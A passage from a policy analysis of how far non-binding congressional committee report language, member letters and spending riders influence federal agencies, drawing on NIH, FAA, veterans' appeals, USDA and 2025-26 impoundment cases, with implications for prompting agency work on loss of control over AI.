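Hegde and Sampat's method cannot rule out causes that change over time. In 1999 researchers traced Rett syndrome, a rare disorder that mostly affects girls, to a single gene. Publications on it rose from 54 in 2000 to 122 in 2001. A discovery like that gives advocates more reason to lobby, committees more reason to mention the disease, and NIH more reason to fund research on it, even if nobody at NIH reads the committee's report. Adjusting for publications removes only part of this problem, because papers appear after scientists' interest has already started to grow.

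NIH's own plans could also produce the pattern. An advocacy group that heard NIH was preparing a call for grant applications on its disease could ask a friendly member of Congress to add a paragraph to the committee report, then take credit for the call. Earlier NIH grants did not predict earmarks, which counts against committees simply endorsing what NIH already funds, but those grants would not reflect a call that NIH was still planning.

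The best evidence for a causal effect is which type of grant grew. A scientific breakthrough should increase both unsolicited proposals and special calls, whereas a committee's request should mainly affect special calls, because officials choose their subjects. The estimates fit the second pattern, but the difference between the two types of grant is too uncertain to settle the matter. A stronger test would use earmarks that appeared or vanished for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a sponsor's death or election defeat. It is reasonable to think that soft earmarks moved some money, but without such a test the size of the effect remains doubtful.

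### Committees write more when they cannot legislate

Much of the other research on report language measures what committees write. Bolton's *Gridlock, Bureaucratic Control, and Nonstatutory Policymaking in Congress* (2022) uses a dataset of House and Senate appropriations reports from fiscal 1923 through 2019. Bolton measured each report's length in words and built an index of provisions that constrain agencies, such as reporting requirements, deadlines and duties to notify the committee.

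He then tested whether these grew when the President's party did not control the chamber, and when gridlock was worse. His measure of gridlock is the range of existing policies that Congress lacks the votes to change. Because some subcommittee chairs write more than others, he compared each chair's reports with the same chair's reports from other years. Reports were longer and more constraining when the other party held the White House and gridlock was relatively high. When gridlock was low, having the other party in the White House made no reliable difference to the number of constraints.

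Committee staff who have worked with an agency for years would probably not write more instructions when laws are hard to pass if they thought the agency ignored those instructions. But members may also want something to show constituents after failing to get a law. Bolton argues that agencies comply because they deal with the committees repeatedly, but his data cannot test this because they record what the committees asked for, not what the agencies did.

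His results also make compliance rates harder to interpret. If committees issue more instructions when they disagree with the President, agencies are likely to dislike a larger share of the instructions they receive. Agencies could then comply with a smaller share even if each instruction had as much influence as before.

*The Constraining Power of the Purse* (Bolton and Thrower 2015) measures agencies' freedom in a way that assumes they obey congressional reports. Bolton and Thrower estimated how much freedom Congress gave agencies from fiscal 1980 through 2013 by combining each agency's budget with the number of report pages instructing it how to spend the money. They had good reason to include reports. An earlier index, based on summaries of major laws, had treated a 1961 appropriation of $500 million for Latin American development as free of constraints, although the Senate committee's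 report asked for an account of the loans twice a year. Bolton and Thrower found that Congress gave agencies more freedom when it was ideologically closer to the President, as theory predicts. That finding is about Congress's behavior and would hold even if agencies ignored the reports.

### Letters about control towers

Members of Congress can also write directly to an agency to ask for money or a project, a practice called letter-marking. It became more important after congressional leaders banned earmarks in 2011, a ban that lasted ten years. Researchers got a chance to study it in 2013, when automatic budget cuts led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to propose closing 189 air traffic control towers run by contractors. The FAA then exempted 24 of them, saying that keeping them open served the national interest.

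In *Agency policy preferences, congressional letter-marking and the allocation of distributive policy benefits*, Mills, Kalaf-Hughes and MacDonald (2015) collected the letters that members of Congress had written in support of their local towers and modeled the FAA's decisions about exemptions. They concluded that letters did not give members the influence they had under earmarking.

The study covers few exemptions, so it could easily miss a modest effect. The FAA was granting exemptions for national reasons, while the members were pleading for their own communities. The study also has no data on the same members trying to save the same towers with earmarks, so its comparison with earmarking is indirect.

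In a 2017 policy study for the think tank R Street, Mills and Kalaf-Hughes presented evidence that members who persist in letter-marking are more likely to get what they ask for. Repeated letters may pressure an agency into agreeing, but members probably also write more often about the towers they have the best case for keeping.

Letters have another weakness as signals. Good Authority's *This is what will make it harder for Congress*, a summary by the study's authors, points out that members can call for spending cuts in public while privately asking agencies to spare their own districts. An agency that knows this has less reason to think ignoring a letter will anger Congress as a whole. Mills and Kalaf-Hughes conclude in *Exit Earmarks, Enter Letter-marks* that the earmark ban gave agencies and the President wide discretion over projects. They cite research by John Hudak of the Brookings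 Institution, who concluded that President Obama used this discretion to shift spending to swing states before the 2012 election.

In the spring of 2013, Congress passed a law that allowed the FAA to move money between accounts, and the FAA used that authority to keep the towers open.

### Letters about veterans' appeals

A much larger study, *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* (Gailmard, Ho and Krass, 2025), found that letters do change what an agency does. It examined about 1.9 million appeals begun between 2003 and 2017 at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits. Members of Congress, or more often their staff, made 79,032 inquiries about 45,266 of these appeals.

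The Board must normally hear cases in the order it receives them. It may move a case forward if the veteran is seriously ill or in severe financial hardship, or for "other sufficient cause", which gives it plenty of discretion. It advanced almost 25% of the appeals that members of Congress asked about and only 3.8% of the others. But members tended to ask about old cases. The first inquiry came, on average, almost four years after the appeal began, and the Board is more likely to advance a case that has waited that long.

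Gailmard and colleagues therefore paired each appeal that received an inquiry with a similar one that did not, where possible. The two veterans had to match on characteristics such as age, sex, period of service and type of legal representative, and had to have filed within a month of each other. The appeal without an inquiry also had to be undecided when a member of Congress first asked about the other. This produced 5,245 pairs.

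| Outcome in the matched pairs | With an inquiry | Without an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Board moved the case forward | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| Veteran won, or got another review, on at least one issue | 68.6% | 63.2% |
| Veteran won on at least one issue | 27.1% | 23.8% |

Cases with an inquiry also reached a decision about 158 days sooner. The Board seems to have deferred slightly more to members of the House Veterans' Affairs Committee. It advanced 15.1% of the cases with inquiries from districts they represented, compared with 12% of those from other districts, a difference of borderline statistical significance. One would expect such a difference if officials worry more about legislators who oversee them.

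Gailmard and colleagues found no sign that cases with inquiries got faster treatment because the Board learned from the inquiry that the veteran was elderly or ill. But cases with inquiries listed more separate claims, such as additional injuries, and this accounted for about a quarter of the estimated effect of inquiries on the number of claims veterans won.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the cases. Veterans who contact Congress may be better at dealing with bureaucracies, and congressional staff may pick stronger cases to pursue. Gailmard and colleagues doubt that staff select cases this way very often, because staff handle inquiries to every agency and can rarely assess a claim in depth. The matched pairs also include only about one in nine appeals that received an inquiry, so the estimates may not apply to the rest.

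The Board could grant the request in a letter by moving one veteran's file ahead of others, who would wait longer and never know why. The FAA had to find money to run a tower during a budget cut. Agencies appear more willing to do what individual members ask when it is easy, as the compliance model predicts. The Board was also deciding individual cases. Gailmard and colleagues found no relationship between the number of inquiries from a House member's district and how a veterans' group rated the member's votes and bills, so the letters were not part of a wider effort to change policy.

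### What binding text adds

Limitation riders are provisions in appropriations acts that forbid an agency to spend money on a particular action. They make a useful comparison because they are legally binding. MacDonald (2010) argued in *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* that riders give Congress more leverage over agencies than scholars had recognized. A follow-up, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald 2013), traced 105 riders that blocked regulations between 1989 and 2009.

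One of them blocked an increase in pesticide fees. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed charging manufacturers more for checking that pesticide residues on food are safe. Congress barred the agency from spending money to finish the regulation, and repeated the ban every year through fiscal 2004. It then passed a law setting the fees itself. Another rider, first enacted in 1988, was still blocking a rule on eligibility for the Indian Health Service in 2009.

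Most riders did not last nearly as long. They expire with the appropriations act, and the median rider survived for two years. MacDonald estimated that the chance of Congress dropping a rider that began under divided government rose by 40% to 72%, depending on the model, once one party controlled both Congress and the White House. This fits his view that Congress uses riders against presidents it disagrees with. He found weaker evidence that riders last longer while the same division continues, and only after adjusting for other features of the riders.

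MacDonald measured how long the riders' bans stayed in law. He did not check whether agencies obeyed each ban, but an agency that defies one breaks the law.

A rider can change policy before it becomes law. In 2001 the Transportation Department planned to let Mexican trucking companies apply to carry goods within the United States. The House voted to bar it from spending money on processing the applications, and President Bush threatened a veto. Negotiators dropped the ban in exchange for safety standards written into the act and $140 million for inspection stations. The House got much of what it wanted even though the ban never took effect, because the administration had good reason to think it might. A paragraph in a committee report seldom poses such an immediate threat.

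Congress can use a spending rider to stop an agency from finishing a rule, but not to make officials prepare well for something. People who want agencies to work on loss of control over AI mostly want them to do more, so riders would not achieve that even if they had the votes.

### From rare diseases to loss of control

In these studies, members asked for benefits that an agency could give to particular people, such as patients with a disease, a town served by an airport, or a veteran with an appeal. The beneficiaries can organize, notice whether the agency delivered, and complain to their representative if it didn't. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026) puts the number of Americans with rare diseases at 25 to 30 million, and some of the groups that represent them lobby year after year. Loss of control over AI threatens nearly everyone, but nobody has yet suffered from it as patients suffer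 from a disease. Advocates can still lobby about it, but a member who takes up the cause can expect few constituents to check whether the agency followed through.

Research funding is a partial exception, because the grants would go to universities and laboratories, which legislators care about. Lab Manager's *Politics Can Influence Who Receives Coveted NIH Research Grants* reports on an earlier study by Hegde and David Mowery, who found that members of Congress steer billions of dollars in NIH money to researchers and institutions in their home states. The closest AI equivalent to a soft earmark for Huntington's would be report language urging a science agency to fund research on a problem such as keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown. The NIH results give some reason to expect an agency to respond to such language, but they are much weaker evidence about whether report language could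 get an agency to test companies' models more strictly or plan for an emergency.

An increase of 3 to 15 percent may also be a poor guide to how much agencies would respond on loss of control. Conditions for influence were unusually good in the NIH case, which suggests a smaller effect. But where an agency spends very little on a subject, a single call for proposals could multiply its spending, though the increase might amount to only a few grants.

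It would also be harder to tell whether the agency had responded. Hegde and Sampat could search for the name of a disease and check their totals against NIH's. Anyone repeating the study for loss of control would have to decide whether to count a grant on software security or the reliability of AI systems. The agency would be equally free to decide what to count when it reported to the committee.

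All of the data also come from before 2025. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* describes how the second Trump administration has refused to disclose, as the law requires, how the White House budget office releases money to agencies. Without that information, committees find it harder to tell whether an agency has ignored them or the White House has held back the agency's funds. NIH has also largely stopped using the grants that responded to earmarks. In *How NIH went from 756 funding announcements to 14 in two years*, a former official who wrote funding announcements for 22 years warns that research on rare diseases will suffer, because few scientists propose it unless NIH signals that it is a priority.

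## What officials and congressional staff report

Spending data can show that an agency moved money after a committee wrote about a subject, but not who in the agency read the committee's text or what they did about it. Officials and committee staff can describe this, although both have reasons to exaggerate how well the system works. Scholars have studied the system for decades, and in 1969 Frederick Mosher reviewed *Government Without Passing Laws*, Michael Kirst's book on how Congress controls appropriations by means other than statutes.

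### From the committee's report to the agency's answer

Staff in the agency's budget office start by listing every request for action in the reports. They usually have several documents to read. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bills*, by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, shows that NIH's staff had to check the House report, the Senate report and the final report for fiscal 2026.

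*Execution*, an undated guide for federal budget staff, describes what should happen next. Staff copy each directive word for word, correcting only obvious typing errors. If the House and Senate address the same subject in different words, the agency answers each separately and cross-references the two answers. An answer should describe the steps the agency is taking, when it expects to carry them out, and any obstacles. An agency that doesn't intend to comply must explain why and say what it will do instead. The committees generally want the answers in time for their hearings on the next budget, where members can ask about them.

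Under the guide, agencies should comply by default, mostly for the same reasons as in the compliance model, including the risk that Congress will put a stricter instruction into the next year's act. But the guide makes exceptions for directives that are illegal or contradict the administration's policy. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can order a department not to comply. The policy exception is a large one for any subject on which the President and a committee disagree. The guide is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of what agencies do.

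OMB also coordinates much of what agencies tell Congress. Richardson (2019) points out in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* that this gives the President a say in what Congress hears from the government's own experts. Congress has sometimes prevented this by statute, using "bypass" provisions that require an agency to send information to Congress without first submitting it to OMB or other executive officials for review. Some cover a single report, and others cover all of an agency's budget requests or its views on pending bills. A committee could use report language to ask for an unreviewed assessment of loss of control over AI, but the request would not bind OMB, so the committee might receive only what the White House allowed the agency to write.

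### A directive and its answer

In its report on the fiscal 2026 agriculture bill, the House Appropriations Committee told the Department of Agriculture to include in its next budget request a single table of everything it owed Congress, with due dates where they applied. USDA published the table in the notes to its fiscal 2027 budget, where anyone can check it. Its five columns give the responsible office, title, source, wording and due date. The table contains what the committee asked for and counts as a document, the second of the four levels of response.

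The list mixes legal duties with non-binding requests, and the source column is the main way to tell them apart. One entry is a section of the appropriations act that bars the department from moving certain funds without approval from both appropriations committees. Nearby entries come only from committee reports. An official working through the list could easily treat them all as the same kind of task.

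The due dates mostly apply to things that are easy to deliver, such as updates and briefings. The Senate committee directed USDA to advertise in local news media in rural areas and to update the committee within 120 days. The House committee encouraged USDA to find programs that could support fiber crops such as hemp and flax, and requested a briefing within 180 days. USDA lists March 12, 2026 for the update and May 11 for the briefing, and officials could meet both deadlines without buying any advertisements or helping any hemp growers.

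The table has no column for whether the department delivered each item. The committee told the budget office to provide that information on request, so the committee may know more than the public does. In one entry, the committee complains about the department's response to a binding requirement. The law requires the department to submit spending plans within 30 days of the act, and the committee writes that earlier plans lacked the detail it needed for oversight.

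It is much easier to count the reports Congress requests than those that arrive late or never. In a 2022 study, GAO urged the Pentagon to collect more data on how well its reporting process performs. Published lists like USDA's can't show what share of reports are late, and neither can an agency's statement that it takes deadlines seriously.

Committees may also lack the staff to read the reports they receive, and a committee that doesn't read them is unlikely to notice when an agency sends a thin one. Richardson cites research that found committee staffing at an all-time low, and notes that Congress gave the legislative branch less money for 2017 than for 2007, after adjusting for inflation.

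### The agency that gave up its guidelines

The most detailed account from inside an agency is about the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a small part of the health department that funds research on the quality and safety of medical care. In *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?*, Ginieczki (2010) studied the agency's dealings with the House and Senate appropriations subcommittees from 1989 to 2009. Ginieczki, who had been AHRQ's congressional liaison for 14 years, drew on that experience, documents, and interviews with ten people: two House appropriators, two appropriations staff members, three former staff members of other committees, two senior AHRQ officials (one of them retired), and a lobbyist.

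Congress created the agency in 1989 partly to develop clinical practice guidelines, which recommend treatments to doctors. After Republicans took control of the House in 1995, the House subcommittee threatened to eliminate the agency's funding and directed it to stop developing guidelines. The agency ended the program in 1996. The case is useful evidence because the agency would have preferred to keep the program, but the threat makes it impossible to know whether an instruction in a report would have been enough by itself. The subcommittee could also see at once whether the agency had stopped.

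The agency later received two requests to do more. In 1998 John Porter, the House subcommittee's chair, called on it to get research findings into medical practice, and it set up a team to do this. In 2010, years after Porter had left Congress, most of its calls for grant and contract proposals still encouraged applicants to look for ways to put findings into practice. Continuing the work after Porter left meets part of the test for a lasting priority, though adding a sentence to a call for proposals takes little effort. The agency had also nearly been abolished, so it had its own reasons to show that its research was useful.

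The other request followed an Institute of Medicine report on medical errors in 1999. The Senate subcommittee under Arlen Specter directed AHRQ to find ways to reduce such errors, and patient safety became a separate line in the agency's budget. Ginieczki credits this work and a later program on health information technology with roughly doubling the agency's budget. AHRQ committed money and sustained the work, but Congress had supplied the money, so the episode is poor evidence that an agency will pay for a committee's request out of funds it already has.

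Ginieczki writes that agencies "almost always oblige" when an appropriations report directs them to act. This claim, made in a footnote, is based on the guidelines case and Ginieczki's own experience, not on a count of directives. The interviewees' ratings don't add much. Asked how much the subcommittees had shaped AHRQ's policies on a scale from 0 to 10, a Senate appropriations staff member answered 9, but she was rating her own committee. Another question compared the appropriations committees with the committees that authorize programs. Ginieczki entered a zero whenever an interviewee rated only one side, which makes the averages unreliable.

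The interviews are more useful for comparing agencies. A former staff director of the House subcommittee thought that appropriators managed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention more closely than AHRQ, and managed NIH least of all because it is so big. If that is right, the NIH spending estimates come from an agency that is unusually hard to influence, and a smaller agency might respond more.

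Several interviewees also said agencies pay far less attention to authorizing committees than to appropriators. A former NIH budget official said NIH had never really paid attention to the authorizing committees. AHRQ's authorization expired in 2005, and the agency carried on with annual appropriations. This fits the prediction that agencies respond most to the people who write their budgets. But a former Senate staff member gave Senator Bill Frist and the Senate health committee a great deal of credit for AHRQ's new name and direction in 1999.

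Over time AHRQ and the subcommittees grew close. A Senate appropriations staff member told Ginieczki that she felt "ownership" of the agency and wanted to protect it during negotiations over health care reform. Ginieczki describes the relationship by then as reciprocal, with the agency helping to shape what the subcommittees wanted from it.

### Directives that officials wanted

GAO's *Congressional Directives* (2008) describes how officials at the Defense, Energy and Transportation departments and the Army Corps of Engineers said they handled congressional instructions about funds, in both statutes and committee reports. Some officials said the instructions had little effect on their ability to meet their goals. Others said they had to move resources away from their own priorities. Still others said the instructions had funded projects they wanted but could not get into their agencies' budget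 requests.

A tally of compliance would count that last group as having complied. The officials who complained of displaced priorities are better evidence of influence, because they were describing a change they did not want and had no obvious reason to invent it, except perhaps to discourage Congress from sending more directives. Officials also complained that instructions often arrived months after they had planned the President's budget.

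It would be hard to tally how often agencies comply with congressional directives, because an agency's compliance rate could change with the definition of a directive even if its behavior stayed the same. GAO found that each agency had its own definition, suited to the committees that oversaw it. When OMB asked for data on earmarks in 2007, the agencies set those definitions aside and used either OMB's or one they had negotiated with OMB.

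### Surveys of drafters and executives

Larger surveys have asked people in Congress and the agencies how they use committee reports. The law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional counsels and published the results in 2013 and 2014. They interviewed 28 staff members of the Offices of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers draft the text of most federal bills (Cross and Gluck, *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, 2020). The counsels surveyed regarded legislative history, which includes committee reports, as the most important guide to a statute's meaning after the text itself.

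For a 2015 study, Christopher Walker, another law professor, asked similar questions of 128 officials who draft regulations at seven executive departments and two independent agencies. About three-quarters said they found legislative history useful for interpreting statutes.

The two surveys suggest that both congressional staff and agency officials take committee reports seriously. But the survey questions were mainly about how to interpret a law, not whether to carry out an instruction that appears only in a report. An official might consult a report to learn what Congress meant by "advanced AI system" and still do nothing about its paragraph on loss of control. Walker's respondents also had good reason to present themselves as faithful to Congress, because its laws give them their authority.

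In 2014, the political scientists Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin used a survey of federal executives to compare how much influence Congress and the White House had over different agencies. They found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees oversaw an agency. Their explanation is that individual members gain from having a role in oversight, but many committees find it harder to act together.

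Agencies with many overseers may differ in other ways, such as handling subjects that presidents care about more, so the number of committees may not be the whole cause. The survey also measured what executives perceived, not what their agencies did. Still, the finding suggests that getting a message about loss of control into as many committees' reports as possible may not strengthen it. If the committees ask for different things, officials can choose the request they like best, and no committee can clearly claim that it was ignored. Officials would find this harder to do if several committees made the same request.

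All of these interviews and surveys took place before 2025, and officials could usually assume then that an agency would be allowed to spend what Congress gave it. Bagenstos (2026) writes that appropriators have remained largely passive since the administration began withholding such money. Agencies still depend on appropriators. According to COSSA, the President proposed cutting NIH's budget by 40 percent for fiscal 2026, and Congress increased it by 0.9 percent. But officials who doubt they will be allowed to spend an increase have less reason to follow a committee's report in order to get one.

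The committees have meanwhile used report language to find out what happened to the money. In the joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, they told the Agriculture Department to list every grant, contract and cooperative agreement that it had delayed, ended or otherwise withheld for more than five days in 2025, and to justify each one. The department recorded the due date as December 12, 2025.

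## What happened when the instructions were missing or disowned

If committee instructions affect how agencies spend money, the spending should change when the instructions disappear or the President disowns them. Both have happened since 2008, though never in conditions that isolate the effect of the instructions.

### The 2008 order on earmarks

In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2008, President George W. Bush threatened to veto spending bills for the next fiscal year that did not halve the number and cost of earmarks. The next day he signed Executive Order 13457, which told agencies not to spend money on the basis of earmarks that appeared only in committee reports or other non-statutory sources. Government Executive's *Bush orders agencies to ignore earmarks* (2008) describes the order as a compromise that pleased nobody. Fiscal conservatives had wanted Bush to cancel earmarks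 Congress had already made, and senior legislators had warned him not to interfere. The order applied only to later legislation, so it did not affect the 11,737 earmarks, worth $16.9 billion, that his budget office had just counted for fiscal 2008.

The order was also less strict than it sounded. The Congressional Research Service's *Bush Administration Policy Regarding Congressionally Originated Earmarks* notes that agencies "should not" fund such earmarks, which is weaker than a ban, and that they could still fund any project they judged to have merit. An official who wanted to please a committee could therefore judge that its project had merit. Because the order dealt with how agencies allocate money, committees could also keep asking for reports and briefings.

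The order was tested only briefly. On October 23, 2008, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies not to fund non-statutory earmarks under the continuing resolution, a temporary funding law that then covered nine of the twelve regular spending bills. Bush left office three months later. Agencies usually hold back on discretionary projects under such laws anyway, so a drop in earmark spending that autumn would be weak evidence that the order worked. Nobody published figures showing whether spending dropped. The Senate Appropriations Committee had directed OMB to report how often agencies gave earmarked projects less than the full amount, but the report was not due until March 2009.

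Outsiders did check compliance with one part of the order, the requirement that agencies post congressional requests for earmarks online. According to the Cause of Action Institute's *OMB Confirms Agencies Required to Disclose Earmarks, Declines to Enforce*, only the Justice and Energy departments had posted anything meaningful. The institute petitioned the Obama administration in 2015 to uphold the order and sued OMB in 2017 after getting no answer. Most agencies seem to have neglected the requirement without consequence, even though an executive order, unlike a committee report, is binding on them.

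Congress mostly responded by waiting. It could have moved its earmarks into statute, but Bush had threatened to veto bills that contained too many of them. The continuing resolution ran until March 6, 2009. Congress finished the remaining nine bills that month, after Barack Obama had taken office, and included thousands of earmarks. The Democrats who controlled Congress had other reasons to prefer negotiating with Obama. Still, any agency that had sided with Bush in his last months would soon have had to deal with the same appropriators after he left.

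### A year without an explanatory statement

On March 15, 2025, President Trump signed a continuing resolution that funded the whole government for the rest of the fiscal year, mostly at 2024 levels. It came with no committee reports or explanatory statement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025), 2024 instructions that Congress had incorporated into law generally still applied, but the rest were at most a sign of what Congress wanted. The lack of a table of allocations also weakened the rules on reprogramming, because it was unclear which shifts of money counted as reprogramming and required notice to the committees.

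Congress had left out explanatory text before, in the full-year continuing resolutions for 2007, 2011 and 2013. In *The Trump-Johnson Full-Year CR* (2025), a fact sheet opposing the 2025 bill, Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that appropriators from both parties had agreed on directives with the administration after earlier full-year resolutions. They expected no such cooperation from Trump. The earlier years therefore offer a rough comparison, since the instructions were also missing then, but under different presidents.

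The Education Department made some of the clearest changes. In *Trump Sidestepped Congress on More Than $1 Billion in Ed. Spending*, Lieberman (2026) compared the department's budget documents with the program levels carried over from earlier years and found that it had shifted more than $700 million between programs. The department removed all funding from four programs and cut eight others. One of the four was a $90 million teacher-training program, whose money went to American history and civics. Historically Black colleges gained $438 million, some of it from funding for Hispanic-serving and other minority-serving institutions.

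| Program or place | Earlier direction | Fiscal 2025 plan or result |
|---|---|---|
| Charter schools | $440 million | $500 million |
| Teacher-training grants (SEED) | $90 million | $0 |
| Educational television for young children | $31 million | $0 |
| Education research, development and dissemination | $245 million | $79 million |
| Army Corps construction in California | Over $125 million | $0 |
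| Army Corps construction in Washington State | About $575 million | $95 million |

*The education directions carried over from earlier budgets. The Army Corps figures come from 2025 House and Senate bills that never became law.*

The U.S. Department of Education justified its changes by citing "existing flexibilities in discretionary grant programs". That justification relies on the same principle as *Lincoln v. Vigil*, that an agency may divide a lump sum as it sees fit within the law. Julia Martin, of a law firm that represents state education agencies, told Lieberman that the lack of written instructions for broad categories such as "Innovation and Improvement" gave the administration legal room to make the changes. All the shifts Lieberman found were in competitive grants. The formula grants that make up most of the department's spending did not change.

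That pattern suggests that the missing instructions mattered, but the administration already wanted to end these programs. The department had canceled most of the teacher-training grants before Congress passed the resolution. Without a table directing the money to new teacher-training grants, the department could more easily spend it on civics.

The research cut is harder to explain by missing instructions. The department's documents attribute it to an unpublished agreement with OMB. In April 2026, as much as $289 million of the 2025 research money was on course to expire unspent that September. Congress appropriated the total by statute, so leaving much of it unspent raises a separate legal question from dividing it differently.

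### Fewer dams for Democratic states

The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, locks and flood defenses, received $1.85 billion for construction without a list of projects to fund. Earlier House and Senate bills had divided the money almost evenly between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states. Under the Corps's plan, Republican-leaning states got nearly two-thirds, according to figures from Democratic appropriations staff in Roll Call's *Red states win, blue states lose in Army Corps spending plan* (2025). The Corps gave no money to a fish passage at Washington State's Howard Hanson Dam, for which both bills had included $500 million.

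Some of these projects would have lost money under any president, because the two bills had each proposed nearly $3 billion for construction and the Corps received only $1.85 billion. Kentucky, a Republican state, lost $218 million for a lock on the Tennessee River, while Maryland and Illinois, both Democratic, gained. But the smaller budget does not explain why Republican-leaning states got almost as much as the bills had offered them while Democratic-leaning states got half or less.

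At a House hearing, Robyn Colosimo, an Army official responsible for civil works, denied that the choices were partisan. She said others had to make "trade-offs that I was not privy to" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). If so, the senior official appropriators could question had not made the decisions they were asking about. A committee cannot easily deter an agency from ignoring its wishes when someone outside the agency makes the choice.

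The resolution did require the agencies to send the appropriations committees spending plans, broken down by program, within 45 days. DeLauro and Murray (2025), the senior Democrats on the House and Senate committees, complained to OMB a month after the deadline that many plans had not arrived. The health department had sent one with 530 asterisks where funding amounts should have been. The Education Department's first plan listed almost $13 billion as "unallocated", and its revised plan still listed $8 billion.

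The compliance model predicted that agencies facing White House opposition would keep sending reports, but later and with less in them. That is roughly what happened here, except that this requirement was in the statute, so the agencies' poor answers can't be blamed on the lack of an explanatory statement.

### Withholding money that Congress had appropriated

The spending plans were part of a wider conflict. Agencies cannot spend their appropriations until OMB releases the money, through a procedure called apportionment. Congress meant this to stop agencies from running out of money before the end of the year. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts presidents from using apportionment, or other means, to withhold money because they disagree with a program. OMB's director, Russell Vought, says those restrictions are unconstitutional.

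On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to pause foreign aid and spending under two of President Biden's main infrastructure and climate laws. A week later, OMB issued a memo telling agencies to pause almost all grants and loans. It withdrew the memo the next day, but agencies went on delaying and canceling grants. GAO found several violations of the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. For example, the federal institute that supports museums and libraries had cut its spending to about 19% of what Congress appropriated, and NIH had terminated more than 1,800 grants. OMB told agencies to disregard GAO's legal conclusions.

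The administration also used the act's procedure for canceling money, called rescission. The President can propose a cancellation and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it, and the Senate can approve it by a simple majority. Congress canceled $9 billion this way in July 2025 with only Republican votes. On August 29 Trump proposed canceling another $5 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO had already concluded that the law does not permit this. A district court ordered the administration to make the money available, but the Supreme Court suspended that order.

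These methods affect report language in two ways. First, an agency may want to carry out a committee's instruction but be unable to get the money from OMB. Second, the Senate usually needs 60 votes to pass a spending bill, so the minority party can bargain for concessions, including paragraphs in the explanatory statement. Those concessions are worth less if the majority can later cancel the money by itself.

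It has also become harder to find out who stopped the money. OMB took its public database of apportionments offline in March 2025, though a court later ordered it to resume publication. OMB then began putting more of the conditions on spending in separate, unpublished plans. The share of apportionment documents that incorporated such plans rose from less than 0.25% to 5.8% within months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's account of the lawsuit, *Protect Democracy Project v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget*. In January 2026 the judge ordered OMB to disclose the plans too.

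Congress could have retaliated by funding the government for only a few weeks at a time, or by holding back money for programs the President valued until he released the rest, but it did neither. The main exception was medical research. After OMB stopped NIH from making new grants in July 2025, a group of senators from both parties urged the White House to let the agency spend its full budget, and OMB gave way. Histed (2026), an NIH scientist and sharp critic of the administration, recounts this in *American biomedical science in 2026*. He considers research one of the few subjects on which Congress has occasionally resisted Trump. The senators had no new statute behind them, but some belonged to the President's party and the program was popular.

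### What Congress put into the 2026 laws

For fiscal 2026, appropriators gave some instructions the force of law, including the Commerce Department's table of economic development grants. Lieberman reports that Congress's February 2026 law covering the Education Department restricts moving money between programs much more explicitly than before. The department has since invited applications for the teacher-training grants it had left without money.

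Congress also wrote one of the administration's changes into law by raising charter school funding to $500 million, the amount the department had chosen to spend. If an agency disregards a committee's figure and Congress then adopts the agency's, the agency has little reason to fear doing the same again.

Some of the new limits on NIH were in the statute, and others were only in the report. The administration had made NIH pay for more grants in full up front instead of year by year, which left less money for new ones. Congress limited this practice in the statute, but only to its 2025 level. That year, the success rate for applications at the National Cancer Institute fell to about half that of the year before. The agreement also included strong directive language on NIH's leadership and governance, according to *The Latest from Washington*, an update from the tropical medicine society ASTMH.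 Histed warns that the administration may ignore the parts that appear only in the report.

Putting an instruction in the statute removes the argument that the agency was free to ignore it, but OMB may still refuse to release the money. The 2026 acts did not bar the President from using the rescission procedure on the money they provided, and did not penalize anyone for what had happened in 2025. An administration spokesperson said that the law had not compromised the President's authority to control spending. Education Week later reported that the White House was holding back $2 billion for education grants.

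### The infectious-disease centers

NIH's Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases, known as CREID, study how viruses spread from wildlife to people. NIH started the network in August 2020 with $17 million in grants and planned to spend about $82 million over five years, according to the American Hospital Association's *NIH funds establish early-warning network for emerging infectious diseases* (2020). NIH terminated the network in June 2025 after judging the research unsafe and a poor use of money. The five years were nearly over by then, so whether NIH would start another round mattered more than the termination.

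Congress then told NIH to spend $18.2 million on the centers, according to The DisInformation Chronicle's *Congress Forces NIH to Reverse Policy*. The newsletter is hostile to the program and blames university lobbyists for the provision. An unnamed health official told the newsletter that there would be a "New CREID program", but that it would not pay to collect dangerous pathogens from places such as bat caves in China.

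If the instruction appeared only in the explanatory statement, NIH would be reviving a program it had publicly rejected because of report language alone, which would be a striking example of that language's power. If the instruction is in the statute, NIH is just obeying the law. The newsletter places the language in the "appropriations bill" and describes it as forcing NIH to spend the money, which points to the statute. But it does not quote the provision, and people often use "the bill" loosely for the whole package. Congress also normally gives the institute that runs CREID a single lump sum, $6.585 billion for 2026, and usually puts directions about a program this small in the statement. The $18.2 million therefore cannot safely count as evidence for the effect of either report language or statute.

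In either case, the official's answer suggests that an agency can more readily comply with a funding figure than with the purpose behind it. NIH accepted the name and the sum but reserved the right to decide what research the new centers would do. That may exclude much of what the old centers did. GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes global health research, says one of the old centers, led by the University of California, Davis, worked to detect new viruses at the edges of forests in regions connected to the Congo and Amazon basins.

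### Did compliance always depend on the White House?

These events may show that agencies followed committee reports only because presidents let them. Earlier full-year continuing resolutions support this reading. Three of them also lacked explanatory statements, but budget experts told Lieberman that they could not recall another administration in recent decades changing program levels that Congress had approved. Sarah Abernathy, who has followed the budget for 28 years as a House staff member and an advocate for education funding, had never seen an administration claim so much authority over program levels.

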